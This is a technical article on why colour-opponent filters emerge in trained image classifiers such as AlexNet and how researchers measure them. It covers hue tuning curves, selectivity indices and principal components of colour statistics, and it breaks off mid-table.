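# Colour-Opponent Features in Trained Vision Networks: Why They Arise and How to Interpret Them

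## Colour inputs, filters and the two explanations

Colour-opponent features are detectors in an artificial vision network that are excited by some colours and suppressed by roughly complementary ones. The opposing colours might be red and cyan, or blue and yellow. These features appear in the first layer of practically every network that learns to classify photographs. Nobody designs these detectors. They form during training, when a rule adjusts the network's numbers using labelled pictures. The name comes from physiology, where researchers had earlier found nerve cells that behave similarly in the visual systems of animals.

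The standard example is AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They trained it on about 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs to choose among 1,000 categories. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, and most of them fall into two kinds. Some are Gabor filters, which respond to edges and look like light and dark grey stripes at a particular orientation. Others are coloured and coarse, either a blob of one colour or two patches side by side in nearly complementary colours.

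AlexNet was too big for the memory of a single graphics processor of its day, so its designers split each convolutional layer across two. Each half of the second layer reads only the first-layer outputs on its own processor, and the two halves first mix in the third layer. After training, the grey oriented filters were on one processor and the coloured filters on the other. Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *Branch Specialization* that the same division appears in retrained copies of AlexNet, in other networks whose first few layers have two branches, and in networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

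The split between colour and orientation filters does not appear in every trained network. Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, trained 16 copies of an AlexNet with two streams that stay separate through all five convolutional layers. The first-layer filters of the two streams differed in colour selectivity in 12 copies. In eight copies they also differed in orientation selectivity and in the fineness of the patterns they responded to. In all eight, the more colour-selective stream was less selective for orientation and responded to coarser patterns.

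The split does not create the two kinds of filter, though. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) removed the split, trained four networks from different random starting weights, and again found oriented edges and blobs of colour in the first layer. The individual filters recurred less reliably than the two kinds did. In one network, 17% of the first-layer filters had no counterpart in another network with a correlation above 0.5. An explanation therefore needs to account for a family of features rather than any particular pair of colours.

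### From pixel to response

A digital photograph stores each pixel as three numbers, the intensities of red, green and blue light. The network receives these RGB values as three input channels. On a scale from 0 to 1, red is (1, 0, 0), cyan is (0, 1, 1), black is (0, 0, 0) and white is (1, 1, 1). Any pixel with three equal values is a shade of grey. Red and cyan are complementary because they add up to white.

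A unit, also called a neuron or a cell in the literature, is one detector in a layer. It takes input from the layer below through a filter, a set of weights with one weight for each input channel at each position in a small patch. The unit multiplies each value in the patch by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. Each filter in AlexNet's first layer has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, and the unit repeats the calculation at points four pixels apart across the whole image. A response's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. Receptive fields grow with depth because units in higher layers combine many neighbouring responses from the layer below.

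One step remains. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces a negative result by zero and leaves a positive one as it is: f(x) = max(0, x). Krizhevsky and colleagues used it because networks with ReLUs learned several times faster than networks with the older S-shaped functions. For colour it has an awkward consequence, which a filter one pixel wide is enough to show. Give it the weights (1, −0.5, −0.5) on red, green and blue, and a bias of zero:

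| Colour | RGB values | Weighted sum | After the ReLU | Unit with reversed signs, after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yellow | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Black, grey, white | three equal values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | (0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cyan | (0, 1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The weights add up to zero, so grey gives a weighted sum of 0 at any brightness. Red gives a positive sum, and cyan gives a negative sum of the same size. The ReLU sets negative sums to 0, so cyan and grey produce the same output, and a later layer that receives only this unit's output cannot distinguish them. A second unit with the weights (−1, 0.5, 0.5) responds to cyan but not to grey, so the two units together preserve the difference.

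A bias can do the same job. With a bias of 1, the original unit gives 2 for red, 1 for grey and 0 for cyan, so that a single unit carries the whole opposition. (Krizhevsky and colleagues also subtracted the training-set average from every pixel. That shifts each weighted sum by a constant, which the bias can absorb.)

Some filters in trained networks have roughly reversed preferences. Tamura (2025), in *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*, built an AlexNet whose first layer had 32 streams of two filters each. In one stream, one filter preferred orange, at 22 degrees on the colour circle, and the other preferred cyan, at 179 degrees. In another stream, both filters responded to vertical edges but were 154 degrees out of phase, so one was light roughly where the other was dark. However, the two filters in a stream tended to prefer similar colours.

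### Single and double opponency

The general definition of opponency comes from electrophysiology. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) defines a neuron as opponent to a space of stimuli if one stimulus in that space excites it and another inhibits it. The space may be colour or position in the visual field. Excitation and inhibition are measured against a baseline, usually the response to a black image, and the results depend a good deal on how the experimenter measures that baseline.

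Physiologists also classify colour-opponent cells by the patterns they respond to. *Cortical double-opponent cells and human color perception* (Shapley, Nunez and Gordon, 2019) sorts all the colour-responsive cells of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area on the route from the eye, into two classes. Single-opponent cells respond well to large areas of uniform colour and have no preferred orientation. Double-opponent cells each respond best to patterns with a particular orientation and a fineness of around two cycles per degree of visual angle. A plain red square therefore drives single-opponent cells well, while a fine checkerboard of red and grey selectively drives double-opponent cells.

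The one-pixel filter in the table is single-opponent. Placing two copies side by side and reversing the signs of the right-hand one makes a double-opponent filter, with weights (1, −0.5, −0.5) on the left and (−1, 0.5, 0.5) on the right. Uniform red gives 1 − 1 = 0, and red beside cyan gives 1 + 1 = 2. White beside black gives 0, because each half gives 0 for any grey from black to white. This colour-contrast detector responds to a transition between two colours, but not to a flat colour or an edge in brightness alone.

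AlexNet's two-sided coloured filters look like this, but appearance alone is not quite enough to show that a filter opposes its input channels. To display a filter, researchers rescale its weights to the range of pixel values, which in a filter with balanced halves turns a weight of zero into mid-grey. The filter just described then appears as a reddish patch beside a cyan one. A filter that reads only the red input channel, with (1, 0, 0) on the left and (−1, 0, 0) on the right, also appears reddish beside a dull cyan, and the two colours are exact complements. Yet it gives 1 for white beside black, the same as for red beside black, so it is an edge detector that uses only one channel. The complementary colours come from reversing the signs of the weights between positions, which is separate from opposition between the input channels. One has to look for that opposition in the weights themselves.

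Tamura uses a colour index that runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the correlations between a filter's red, green and blue weights. Two grey edge filters scored about 0.003, and two filters that responded most strongly to magenta scored about 0.99.

### Receptor signals and Hering's colours

The word "opponent" has two meanings in the study of human and animal vision, and neither fits a network exactly.

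The human retina has three classes of cone receptor, most sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths. A cone-opponent cell is excited by some cones and inhibited by others, so its response reflects a difference between their signals. These cells occur in the retina and in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to the cortex.

The other meaning concerns how colours look. The physiologist Ewald Hering held that red, green, blue and yellow are unique hues, none of which looks like a blend of the others, and he paired red with green and blue with yellow as opposites.

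For a time, the responses of colour-opponent cells seemed to match Hering's opponent hues. In 1966 De Valois, Abramov and Jacobs recorded from the geniculate nucleus of a primate and found cells excited by red and inhibited by green, cells excited by blue and inhibited by yellow, and the reverse of each. In 1984 Derrington, Krauskopf and Lennie measured the preferred colour directions of such cells in macaques more closely and found that they lined up with cone responses instead of Hering's hues. Harris and colleagues, who recount this history, conclude that "cone opponent" better describes cells early in the pathway. They also cite Pridmore's argument that so-called red–green opponency is really between magenta and cyan, which are complementary colours.

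AlexNet's inputs are the RGB values of image files, not cone responses, so a filter that weighs red against green and blue subtracts quantities that no retina measures. Filters also have nothing to do with unique hues, which depend on how colours look to an observer. The filter in the table opposes red to cyan, whereas Hering opposed red to green. Network features are opponent-like only in the sense that, as with biological ones, some colours increase the response and others decrease it.

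### The redundancy account and the semantic account

One explanation for why training produces this pattern, the redundancy account, is that the three colour values in photographs are correlated. Light and shade raise and lower them together, so a pixel with a high red value usually has high green and blue values too. If three units each copied one input channel, they would all mostly encode brightness, and colour would appear only in the small differences between them. One sum and two differences hold the same information with far less repetition, and the differences are opponent filters.

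The best support for the redundancy account comes from methods that use no labels. Harris and colleagues describe 2015 work in which Wang, Cottrell and Kanan applied independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components in data, to photographs of natural scenes. They obtained oriented edges that opposed dark to light, yellow to blue and red to green. But nothing in AlexNet's training objective rewards a filter for avoiding repetition, so anyone who holds the redundancy account needs to explain how correlated inputs shape the weights of a network whose only task is to name the object.

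The semantic account starts from the classification task. Apart from weight decay, which slightly shrinks all the weights, training changes a filter only in directions that reduce classification error. Colour helps with classification because many fruits, birds and landscapes have characteristic colours. Differences between colour channels are especially useful because a shadow changes them less than it changes the raw values. Krizhevsky and colleagues relied on the similar idea that an object stays the same when the intensity or colour of the light changes. During training, they randomly shifted each image's RGB values along the main directions of colour variation in ImageNet, which lowered the top-1 error rate by more than 1%.

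Some evidence suggests that networks use their colour features. When Tamura deleted the colour-related stream from trained networks, recognition of animate things got worse, while deleting the shape-related stream hurt recognition of both animate and inanimate things. But a trained network would also use colour features that had arisen for some other reason, so its dependence on them is weak evidence about why they arose.

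The semantic account is also incomplete. Labels give a network a reason to keep colour information, but much less reason to put it into opponent form in the first layer. If first-layer units copied the red, green and blue values, the ReLU would leave them unchanged, because pixel values on the 0-to-1 scale are never negative. The second layer could then compute whatever differences it needed.

Both accounts can therefore be true. The usefulness of colour may explain why a classifier uses units for a signal that is small compared with brightness, and the correlation between input channels may explain why those units compute differences. The more useful question is how much of the pattern would remain if one cause were missing.

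Several tests could help show whether opponent filters arise because they are useful for naming objects or because the colour channels are correlated. One is to train on the same photographs with no labels or with random labels. If usefulness for naming objects is the cause, the opponent filters should fade. Another is to keep the labels but apply a linear transformation that removes the correlation between the channels. If correlation is the cause, the filters should then stop opposing the transformed channels in any systematic way. A third is to keep the correlation but break the link between colour and category, for instance by rotating the hues of each photograph by a random amount. Finally, one could check whether the colour directions of the learned filters lie closer to the directions in which photographs vary or to the directions that best separate the categories.

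Harris, Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, ran an experiment similar to the hue rotation. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after randomly shuffling the colour channels. Colour opponency disappeared completely, while spatial opponency remained. They attribute the result to the statistics of natural images, which sounds like the redundancy account. But the shuffle must have varied between images, since one fixed reordering would only have renamed the channels. A varying shuffle leaves the three channels about as correlated as before, but it destroys the connection between particular hues and particular categories. The result therefore fits the semantic account at least as well. A defender of the redundancy account could reply that shuffling also makes the three channels statistically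 alike, so no single colour axis stands out for a filter to learn.

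## How to tell whether a unit is colour-opponent

Shuffling the colour channels removes all or nearly all colour-opponent units but leaves spatially opponent ones. This finding relies on a rule for deciding which units are opponent. Researchers use several, and a unit can count as opponent under one rule but not another. Even the simple filter from the previous section, with weights (1, −0.5, −0.5) on red, green and blue, can be classified either way, depending on its bias, the baseline image and how the researcher averages its responses.

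### Reading colours from a picture

The simplest method is to display a first-layer filter as an image and name the colours that appear. Software converts the weights to pixel values by shifting and scaling them so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1.

The rescaling can produce colours that don't reflect the weights. Schütt and Ma (2022) warn about this in *Unsupervised learning of features and object boundaries from local prediction*, where several of the filters they show have similar weights on red and green. These filters look yellow where those weights are positive and blue where they are negative, even if the blue weight is zero.

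For example, suppose a filter has the weights (1, 1, 0) on its left half and (−1, −1, 0) on its right half. Rescaling turns −1 into 0, 0 into 0.5 and 1 into 1, so the left half becomes (1, 1, 0.5), a pale yellow, and the right half becomes (0, 0, 0.5), a dark blue. Yet blue light anywhere in the receptive field adds nothing to the weighted sum, while white on the left and black on the right gives 2, so the filter detects edges in brightness.

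A filter can look strongly coloured even if it has no negative weights. The one-pixel weights (1, 0.8, 0.2) become (1, 0.75, 0) when rescaled for display, which is a vivid orange. Blue slightly excites this unit, although the orange could be read as a sign that blue suppresses it.

The remedy is to print the filter's weights as numbers. Beside some of their pictures, Schütt and Ma plot the filter's average weight on each input channel. This works well for filters like theirs, whose weights hardly change from one position to the next. If a filter has two opposite halves, their weights cancel in the average, so one has to read the weights position by position.

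Deeper units have no such picture, because their weights apply to the outputs of other units, not to colours. For four units in the second layer of a small network, Harris and colleagues instead computed the gradient, which is the rate at which a unit's output changes with each input value. They computed it at a blank image with every value set to 0.01, because at zero the ReLU could have blocked the gradient. In the resulting pictures, units 1, 3 and 4 looked like grey edge filters. Unit 2 looked like a centre of one colour inside a surround of another, either red and blue or magenta and cyan.

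For all four units, the response measurements contradicted what the pictures suggested about colour. The three units that looked grey were colour-opponent, but unit 2 was not, because it responded above its baseline to every hue, most strongly to blue. The pictures were also so noisy that unit 1's could arguably be read as showing a dark centre and a magenta surround.

In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017) similarly found that general-purpose methods for visualising deep features produced colours that corresponded only spuriously to those that activated the units. They therefore left these methods out of their analysis.

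### The hue tuning curve

Harris and colleagues turn the physiological definition of opponency into a test for colour. Their stimuli are colours at every whole degree of hue, with saturation 1 and lightness 0.5. These are the most vivid colours that RGB values can express: red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120, cyan at 180, blue at 240 and magenta at 300. (Physiologists had varied the wavelength of light, but no exact conversion from wavelength to RGB exists.)

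The researcher feeds each colour to the network and plots the unit's response against hue to get its tuning curve. The baseline is the unit's response to a black image, in which every value is zero. A unit is opponent if some hues raise its response above the baseline and others lower it below the baseline. It is non-opponent if it responds but its curve stays on one side of the baseline, and unresponsive if no hue changes its response.

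For a first-layer unit, one can work out the result from the weights. A uniform image has the same colour at every position, so only the total weight on each input channel matters. With totals W_R, W_G and W_B and bias b, the response to the colour (R, G, B) is

response = max(0, W_R × R + W_G × G + W_B × B + b)

and the response to black is max(0, b). Before the ReLU, the colour raises or lowers the sum by W_R × R + W_G × G + W_B × B, whatever the bias. Pure red, green and blue are among the stimuli, so some hues raise the sum and others lower it exactly when at least one total is positive and at least one is negative. The bias then determines whether the decrease survives the ReLU:

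| Image | Weighted sum without bias | Output, bias −1 | Output, bias 0 | Output, bias 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Yellow | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyan | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdict | | Unresponsive | Non-opponent | Opponent |

The weights are (1, −0.5, −0.5) throughout. With a bias of zero, black produces an output of zero, the lowest a ReLU can give, so no colour can push the response below this baseline. Classing the unit as "non-opponent" is correct for its output but not for its weights, which subtract green and blue from red. The reversed-sign partner from the previous section is also classed as non-opponent, although the two units together preserve the difference between red and cyan.

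Applying the rule to the value before the ReLU removes this dependence in the first layer. Harris and colleagues use that value to find the hue that inhibits a unit most, because many hues may give the same lowest output after the ReLU. But they seem to classify units by the output after the ReLU, since they attribute unresponsive units to clipping at zero.

This matters for one of their controls, in which they found no colour-opponent units in networks with random weights and concluded that training produces the opponency. But if the biases started at zero, as is usual with their initialisation method, no other result was possible, because a black image would give zero in every layer and no response after the ReLU could be lower. Before the ReLU, three random totals, each as likely to be positive as negative, would have mixed signs three times out of four, so mixed signs alone are an easy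 test to pass.

The rule also has no tolerance, so any dip below the baseline counts, however small. Harris and colleagues chose this because response sizes differ between units, and a fixed margin would be strict for some units and lenient for others. As a result, a tiny negative weight is enough to make a unit count as opponent. For example, a unit with weights (1, 1, −0.001) and a bias of 0.5 gives 0.5 for black, 2.5 for yellow and 0.499 for blue. It counts as opponent even though its response falls below the baseline at only one of the 360 hues, 240 degrees.

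A relative measure, such as the largest decrease below the baseline divided by the largest increase above it, would meet the objection to a fixed margin. Using values before the ReLU, this ratio is 1 for weights (1, −0.5, −0.5) and 0.0005 for (1, 1, −0.001). Multiplying all the weights and the bias by ten doesn't change it.

### Why the baseline image matters

Using black as the baseline makes the test much stricter than using mid-grey would. At saturation 1 and lightness 0.5, opposite hues add up to white, so they change a weighted sum by equal amounts in opposite directions relative to mid-grey. With a mid-grey baseline, even a pure brightness detector with weights (1, 1, 1) would pass as colour-opponent, because it gives 1 for red, 1.5 for mid-grey and 2 for cyan. With a black baseline, the same unit is correctly classed as non-opponent.

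A researcher can switch to a grey baseline by accident. Many networks subtract the average colour of the training photographs before the first layer, so an input of zeros represents that average, which is usually fairly close to mid-grey, rather than black.

The brightness detector also shows that a wavy tuning curve is not evidence of colour tuning. The three RGB values add up to 1 for red, green and blue but to 2 for yellow, cyan and magenta, so the detector's curve has three peaks. The position of a peak needs similar caution, because RGB values change linearly between these six hues. Before the ReLU, a first-layer unit therefore always reaches its maximum at one of the six, or ties along a line between two of them. Harris and colleagues found this alignment in untrained networks and attributed it to a quirk of the architecture.

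Uniform colours also fail to reveal a colour-contrast detector. The one built in the previous section has the weights (1, −0.5, −0.5) on the left and (−1, 0.5, 0.5) on the right. Each colour channel's weights add up to zero across the two sides, so the detector stays at its baseline for any uniform colour. Harris and colleagues test for spatial opponency with grey striped patterns, which also leave it at baseline because the three weights at each position add up to zero. They count a unit as double-opponent if it passes both tests, so an ideal colour-contrast detector, which fails both, would be classified as unresponsive.

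Trained weights seldom cancel exactly, so under the zero-tolerance rule, the small remainder in a nearly balanced detector determines its classification. A stimulus with red on one side and cyan on the other would test such a unit directly.

### The patches that excite a unit most

Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, applied colour-selectivity indices to a trained network, using ImageNet photographs and synthetic versions of them. Their method first finds the image patches that excite a unit most, then averages them, weighting each patch in proportion to the response it produced. The result is a small picture called the neuron feature. The number of patches varies. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), for example, averaged 50 in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*.

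Two different calculations are called the colour-selectivity index. In *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017), Rafegas, Vanrell, Alexandre and Arias compute it from the colours of the neuron feature. They find the first principal component of these colours, which is the direction in colour space along which the pixels vary most. The index is the angle between this direction and the intensity axis, which runs from dark to light. A weighting makes small coloured areas count more.

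A grey neuron feature varies mainly in brightness, so its angle is near zero. For example, in plain RGB coordinates without the extra weighting, a neuron feature that shades from dark red to bright red has an angle of 55 degrees, and one divided between red and cyan has an angle of 71 degrees. A high angle therefore indicates that the average patch contains colour, whether or not it also contains a second, opposing colour.

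The other calculation uses responses. Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, write it out as one minus a ratio. If a_j is the unit's response to its j-th top patch and a′_j its response to a greyscale copy of that patch, then

index = 1 − (sum of all a′_j) / (sum of all a_j)

Each response is first divided by the unit's highest response, but this divisor cancels in the ratio. The index is 0 if the grey copies excite the unit as much as the colour originals do, and 1 if they do not excite it at all.

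A unit that detects the shape of a school bus has yellow top patches because school buses are yellow, so the angle is large. If grey buses excite it equally, though, the response index is 0. Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues point out that using the neuron feature to interpret a unit assumes that the unit's colour properties match those of its average patch.

The response index can be high even when a unit has no colour opposition. Suppose a unit has weights (1, 0, 0) for red, green and blue, a bias of −0.5, and top patches that are pure red. The usual greyscale conversion gives the grey copies a red value of about 0.3, which is below the unit's threshold of 0.5. The index is therefore 1, although none of the unit's weights is negative.

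Lengyel and colleagues averaged a selectivity measure from Rafegas and Vanrell over all the units of a network to compare how much different datasets depend on colour. The average is reasonable for that purpose, but it cannot distinguish a few highly selective units from many slightly selective ones, and it does not measure opponency.

### Two opposite hues without opposition

In 2018 Rafegas and Vanrell suggested that a unit is double-opponent if it is selective for two colours roughly opposite in hue. Harris and colleagues object that the image patches that activate a unit most do not show what inhibits it. We therefore cannot tell from the patches whether a unit places red and cyan at opposite ends of one scale or responds to both without distinguishing them.

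A second-layer unit is of the second type if it adds the outputs of two first-layer units, one with the weights (1, −0.5, −0.5) and the other with the signs reversed. It gives 1 for red, 1 for cyan and 0 for black, grey and white. Its top patches are red or cyan, but neither colour lowers its response, and one cannot tell from its output which was present. A second-layer unit that instead subtracts the cyan signal from the red one, with a bias of 1, does oppose the two colours, giving 2 for red, 1 for grey and 0 for cyan.

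The two selectivity indices give opposite results for the adding unit. An equal mixture of red and cyan patches averages to grey, so the angle is close to zero. The unit does not respond to the grey copies, so the response index is 1.

A colour-contrast detector can also have red and cyan in its top patches, but each colour is always on the same side. Swapping the colours distinguishes it from the adding unit, because the contrast detector's response falls while the adding unit's stays the same.

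### Colour images against grey ones

Engilberge and colleagues also compare colour with greyscale, but they use every image in a dataset instead of each unit's favourite patches. They took about 3,000 images from the PASCAL VOC collection and about 15,000 from ImageNet, and tested AlexNet and a deeper classifier called VGG-19. For a convolutional unit, they first average the response over all positions in the image. The colour sensitivity of the unit is then

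sensitivity = (mean response to the colour images) − (mean response to their greyscale versions)

A unit is colour-sensitive if the absolute value of this difference exceeds twice the standard deviation of the differences in its layer.

This threshold largely fixes the share of units that pass. If the differences in a layer follow a bell curve around zero, about 5% of the units exceed it, however strongly the layer depends on colour. Engilberge and colleagues report 7.1%. Their figure varies little between layers, which reflects the threshold more than the network.

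Averaging over images causes a more serious problem for anyone looking for opponency. Colours that raise a unit's response cancel colours that lower it. The filter (1, −0.5, −0.5) shows how far this can go. The last column below assumes a dataset in which half of the images are uniformly red and half uniformly cyan:

| Bias | Hue test against black, after the ReLU | Response index, pure red patches | Colour sensitivity, half red and half cyan |
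|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-opponent | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Opponent | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Opponent | 0.5 | 0 |

With a bias of 1, red raises the response by 1 and cyan lowers it by 1. These changes cancel in the average, so the unit that shows the opposition most fully has a colour sensitivity of zero. Taking the absolute difference for each image before averaging would give 1. The response index also falls as the bias rises, because a larger share of the response also occurs for grey.

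A large difference does not prove colour tuning either. Converting an image to greyscale can erase the edge between differently coloured regions, such as a red berry and the leaf behind it, if they have the same grey value. A unit that detects the berry's outline would then stop responding, even if it had no preference for red.

To find out which colours each colour-sensitive unit responds to, Engilberge and colleagues show it 100 uniform images with hues evenly spaced around the hue circle, at full saturation and value. Harris and colleagues sample the same circle in 360 steps. Engilberge and colleagues then count the local maxima in the curve of the unit's response against hue, treating a single maximum as a sign that the unit prefers one hue.

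Some curves are hard to interpret. One unit in a late layer of VGG-19 has peaks at both red and green, which raises the same difficulty as finding two colours among the top patches. Another responds to nearly every hue except one. Engilberge and colleagues take this to mean that the missing colour reduces the unit's activation, but the sweep has no baseline, so we can't tell whether the response to that colour fell below the response to black or the colour just failed to excite the unit.

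Other colour-sensitive units do not respond to any uniform image, presumably because they respond only to a shape or a texture. One can test these units by rotating the hues of a photograph that excites them. Lengyel and colleagues, who build networks that apply the same filter in several hues, treat a change of hue as a rotation of RGB values around the line from black to white. Rotating by 120 degrees turns red exactly into green. Rotating by 180 degrees turns red into (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), which is not a valid colour, and clipping the negative value to zero leaves a dull cyan. Less vivid colours produce invalid values less often. The rotation also keeps the sum of the three values constant, so brightness changes less than it does around the circle of vivid hues.

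The most direct way to tell whether a first-layer unit is colour-opponent is to examine the signs and sizes of its weights at each position. For a deeper unit, the best available evidence is a response above a stated baseline for one colour and below it for another, measured on patterns that the unit responds to. Testing whether later layers use this difference is a separate step that requires changing the unit's output.

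| Measurement | What it establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a first-layer filter | The rough layout of its weights | The true signs of the weights, which rescaling can disguise; the bias |
| Hue tuning curve against black (Harris and colleagues) | Whether uniform colours both raise and lower the output | Opposition that the ReLU clips; balanced colour-contrast detectors; how strong the inhibition is |
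| Angle index from the average patch (Rafegas and colleagues) | Whether the average of the most exciting patches is coloured | Inhibition; colours that cancel in the average; whether the unit needs the colour |
| Response index from the top patches (Rafegas and Vanrell) | How much of the unit's strongest responses depends on colour | Inhibition; which colours matter |
| Mean colour response minus mean grey response (Engilberge and colleagues) | Whether colour changes the average response over a dataset | Increases and decreases that cancel; edges that disappear in greyscale |
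| Hue sweep without a baseline (Engilberge and colleagues) | Which uniform colours give the highest and lowest responses | Whether a low response means inhibition; units that need shape or texture |

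## How natural colour statistics produce opponent axes

Measuring a unit's responses can show that it is colour-opponent, but not why training produced it. According to the redundancy account, such units arise because the colour channels are correlated. Physiologists proposed this explanation for eyes decades before AlexNet. Its mathematics requires only pixel data, so one can work out what the correlation implies for an efficient code before asking whether a classifier learns one.

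### Barlow's redundancy reduction

Sensory relays are the junctions where nerve cells pass signals on towards the brain. Barlow (1961) proposed in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* that these relays recode messages to remove redundancy while losing little information. Newspapers similarly don't report that the sun set last night, because readers will assume that it did.

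The definition comes from information theory. A message with probability P carries −log P units of information, so rare messages carry more. If messages carry H units and last for a time T on average, and the channel could convey at most C units per unit of time, then

redundancy = 1 − H / (C × T)

Redundancy is the unused fraction of a channel's capacity. A code that gives every input its own output loses no information, so it reduces redundancy by fitting the same messages into a smaller channel. In Barlow's simplified nervous system, that means using fewer impulses, so common inputs should get outputs with few impulses and rare inputs should get outputs with many.

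He works through a case with two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y, in which B hardly ever fires without A. The frequencies below are made up for illustration:

| Input | Times in 100 | Input impulses | Output | Output impulses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| A and B | 14 | 2 | Y alone | 1 |
| A alone | 5 | 1 | X alone | 1 |
| B alone | 1 | 1 | X and Y | 2 |

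The code cuts the total from 34 impulses to 21. Fibre X now fires exactly when A and B differ, although the code was designed only to save impulses. A colour-opponent unit is a graded version of X because it responds to the difference between two signals that usually agree.

Barlow also discussed a "password" hypothesis, in which relays detect the stimuli that matter for an animal's behaviour, such as the small moving objects that frogs snap at. This resembles the semantic account. A password detector discards most of the incoming information that a redundancy-reducing code would keep, but Barlow did not consider the two hypotheses mutually exclusive.

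### Principal components of three correlated channels

In 1983 Buchsbaum and Gottschalk applied redundancy reduction to colour. They looked for a linear transformation, with new axes at right angles, that would remove the correlations between the three cone signals. Buchsbaum and Gottschalk used model stimuli instead of real scenes, according to *Statistics of cone responses to natural images* (Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao, 1998). The transformation produced one channel resembling luminance and two opponent channels, blue–yellow and red–green.

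The method is principal component analysis, or PCA, and three colour channels are few enough to do it by hand. Suppose that the red, green and blue values of a set of pixels each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with these correlations:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Green | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Blue | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 |

The numbers are illustrative. Green correlates more with red and with blue than red and blue do with each other, because green lies between them in the spectrum.

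We can write this table as a matrix C. A unit with weights w produces an output with variance wᵀCw. PCA finds the weights of length 1 that give the largest variance, then repeats the search among weights at right angles to all those already found. Each solution satisfies Cw = λw, where λ is the variance along w.

Red minus blue, w = (1, 0, −1), is one solution. Multiplying it by C gives (0.15, 0, −0.15), so λ = 0.15. The other two directions are at right angles to it and therefore have equal weights on red and blue, so we can write them as (1, k, 1). For these, Cw = λw requires

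λ = 1.85 + 0.95k and λk = 1.9 + k

Eliminating k leaves λ² − 2.85λ + 0.045 = 0. The solutions are λ ≈ 2.834, with k ≈ 1.04, and λ ≈ 0.016, with k ≈ −1.93. After scaling each direction to length 1, and reversing the signs of the last one, which makes no difference to its variance, we get:

| Principal component | Weights on red, green, blue | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | (0.570, 0.591, 0.570) | 2.834 | 94.5% |
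| Red against blue | (0.707, 0, −0.707) | 0.150 | 5.0% |
| Green against magenta | (−0.418, 0.807, −0.418) | 0.016 | 0.5% |

Two of the three components are necessarily opponent, because the brightness weights are all positive and any direction at right angles to them must mix positive and negative weights for the products to add up to zero. Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski (2002), in *Color opponency is an efficient representation of spectral properties in natural scenes*, regard this as a shortcoming of PCA, since it makes opponency inevitable and a visual system need not use axes at right angles.

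Decorrelation produces opponency even when the axes don't have to be orthogonal. If all the input channels are positively correlated and two units have only positive weights, their outputs are also positively correlated. So among linear units with uncorrelated outputs, at most one can have weights that all share a sign, and the rest must subtract some channels from others. An opponent axis found by decorrelation is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond positive correlation between the channels. The colours on the axis and the amount of variance along it are more informative.

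The correlations don't always determine those colours. Suppose all three correlations equal 0.9. Brightness, with weights proportional to (1, 1, 1), then has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8. Any weights that add up to zero give a variance of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so red against cyan, green against magenta and every direction between them have the same variance. PCA still gives two opponent axes, but their orientation within the plane of colour differences is arbitrary.

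Harris and colleagues created this situation by shuffling the colour channels. Shuffling them differently for each image replaces the correlations in the table with their average, 0.917, and gives every colour difference a variance of 0.083. No colour axis then has more variance than the others, but decorrelating the channels would still require opponent filters. Colour opponency nevertheless disappeared, which counts against the simplest form of the redundancy account, unless learning somehow depends on one colour axis having more variance.

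### Colour in natural scenes

Ruderman and colleagues measured the correlations in 12 outdoor scenes, mostly of foliage, around Baltimore and Brisbane, photographing each at 43 successive wavelengths. From these spectra they calculated the responses of the long-, middle- and short-wavelength cones (L, M and S) at 196,608 pixels. They then took logarithms, so that equal distances correspond to equal percentage changes in light, and subtracted each image's average.

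The principal components came out very close to whole-number combinations of the cone signals:

| Axis | Combination | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achromatic | L + M + S | 0.353 | 95.8% |
| Yellow–blue | L + M − 2S | 0.0732 | 4.1% |
| Red–green | L − M | 0.00745 | 0.04% |

The standard deviation on the red–green axis corresponds to fluctuations of only about 1.7%. The colour names are approximate because these are cone-opponent axes, not Hering's hues.

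Ruderman and colleagues then tested whether the axes depended on the scenes. The sensitivities of the cones overlap, especially those of L and M, so the same light excites both. They calculated the responses to artificial spectra in which the light at each wavelength varied independently, and again found one achromatic and two similar opponent axes. However, the standard deviations along the first two axes were nearly equal, at 1.10 and 0.965, whereas in the foliage the first was almost five times the second. So the cones alone can account for the approximate directions of the axes, but not for how strongly brightness dominates.

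If opponency depended on the overlap of human cones, it would tell us little about AlexNet, which reads RGB values. Lee and colleagues separated the two influences by inventing receptors whose sensitivities did not overlap. They report these correlations between the long- and middle-wavelength signals:

| Spectra | Human cones | Non-overlapping receptors |
|---|---|---|
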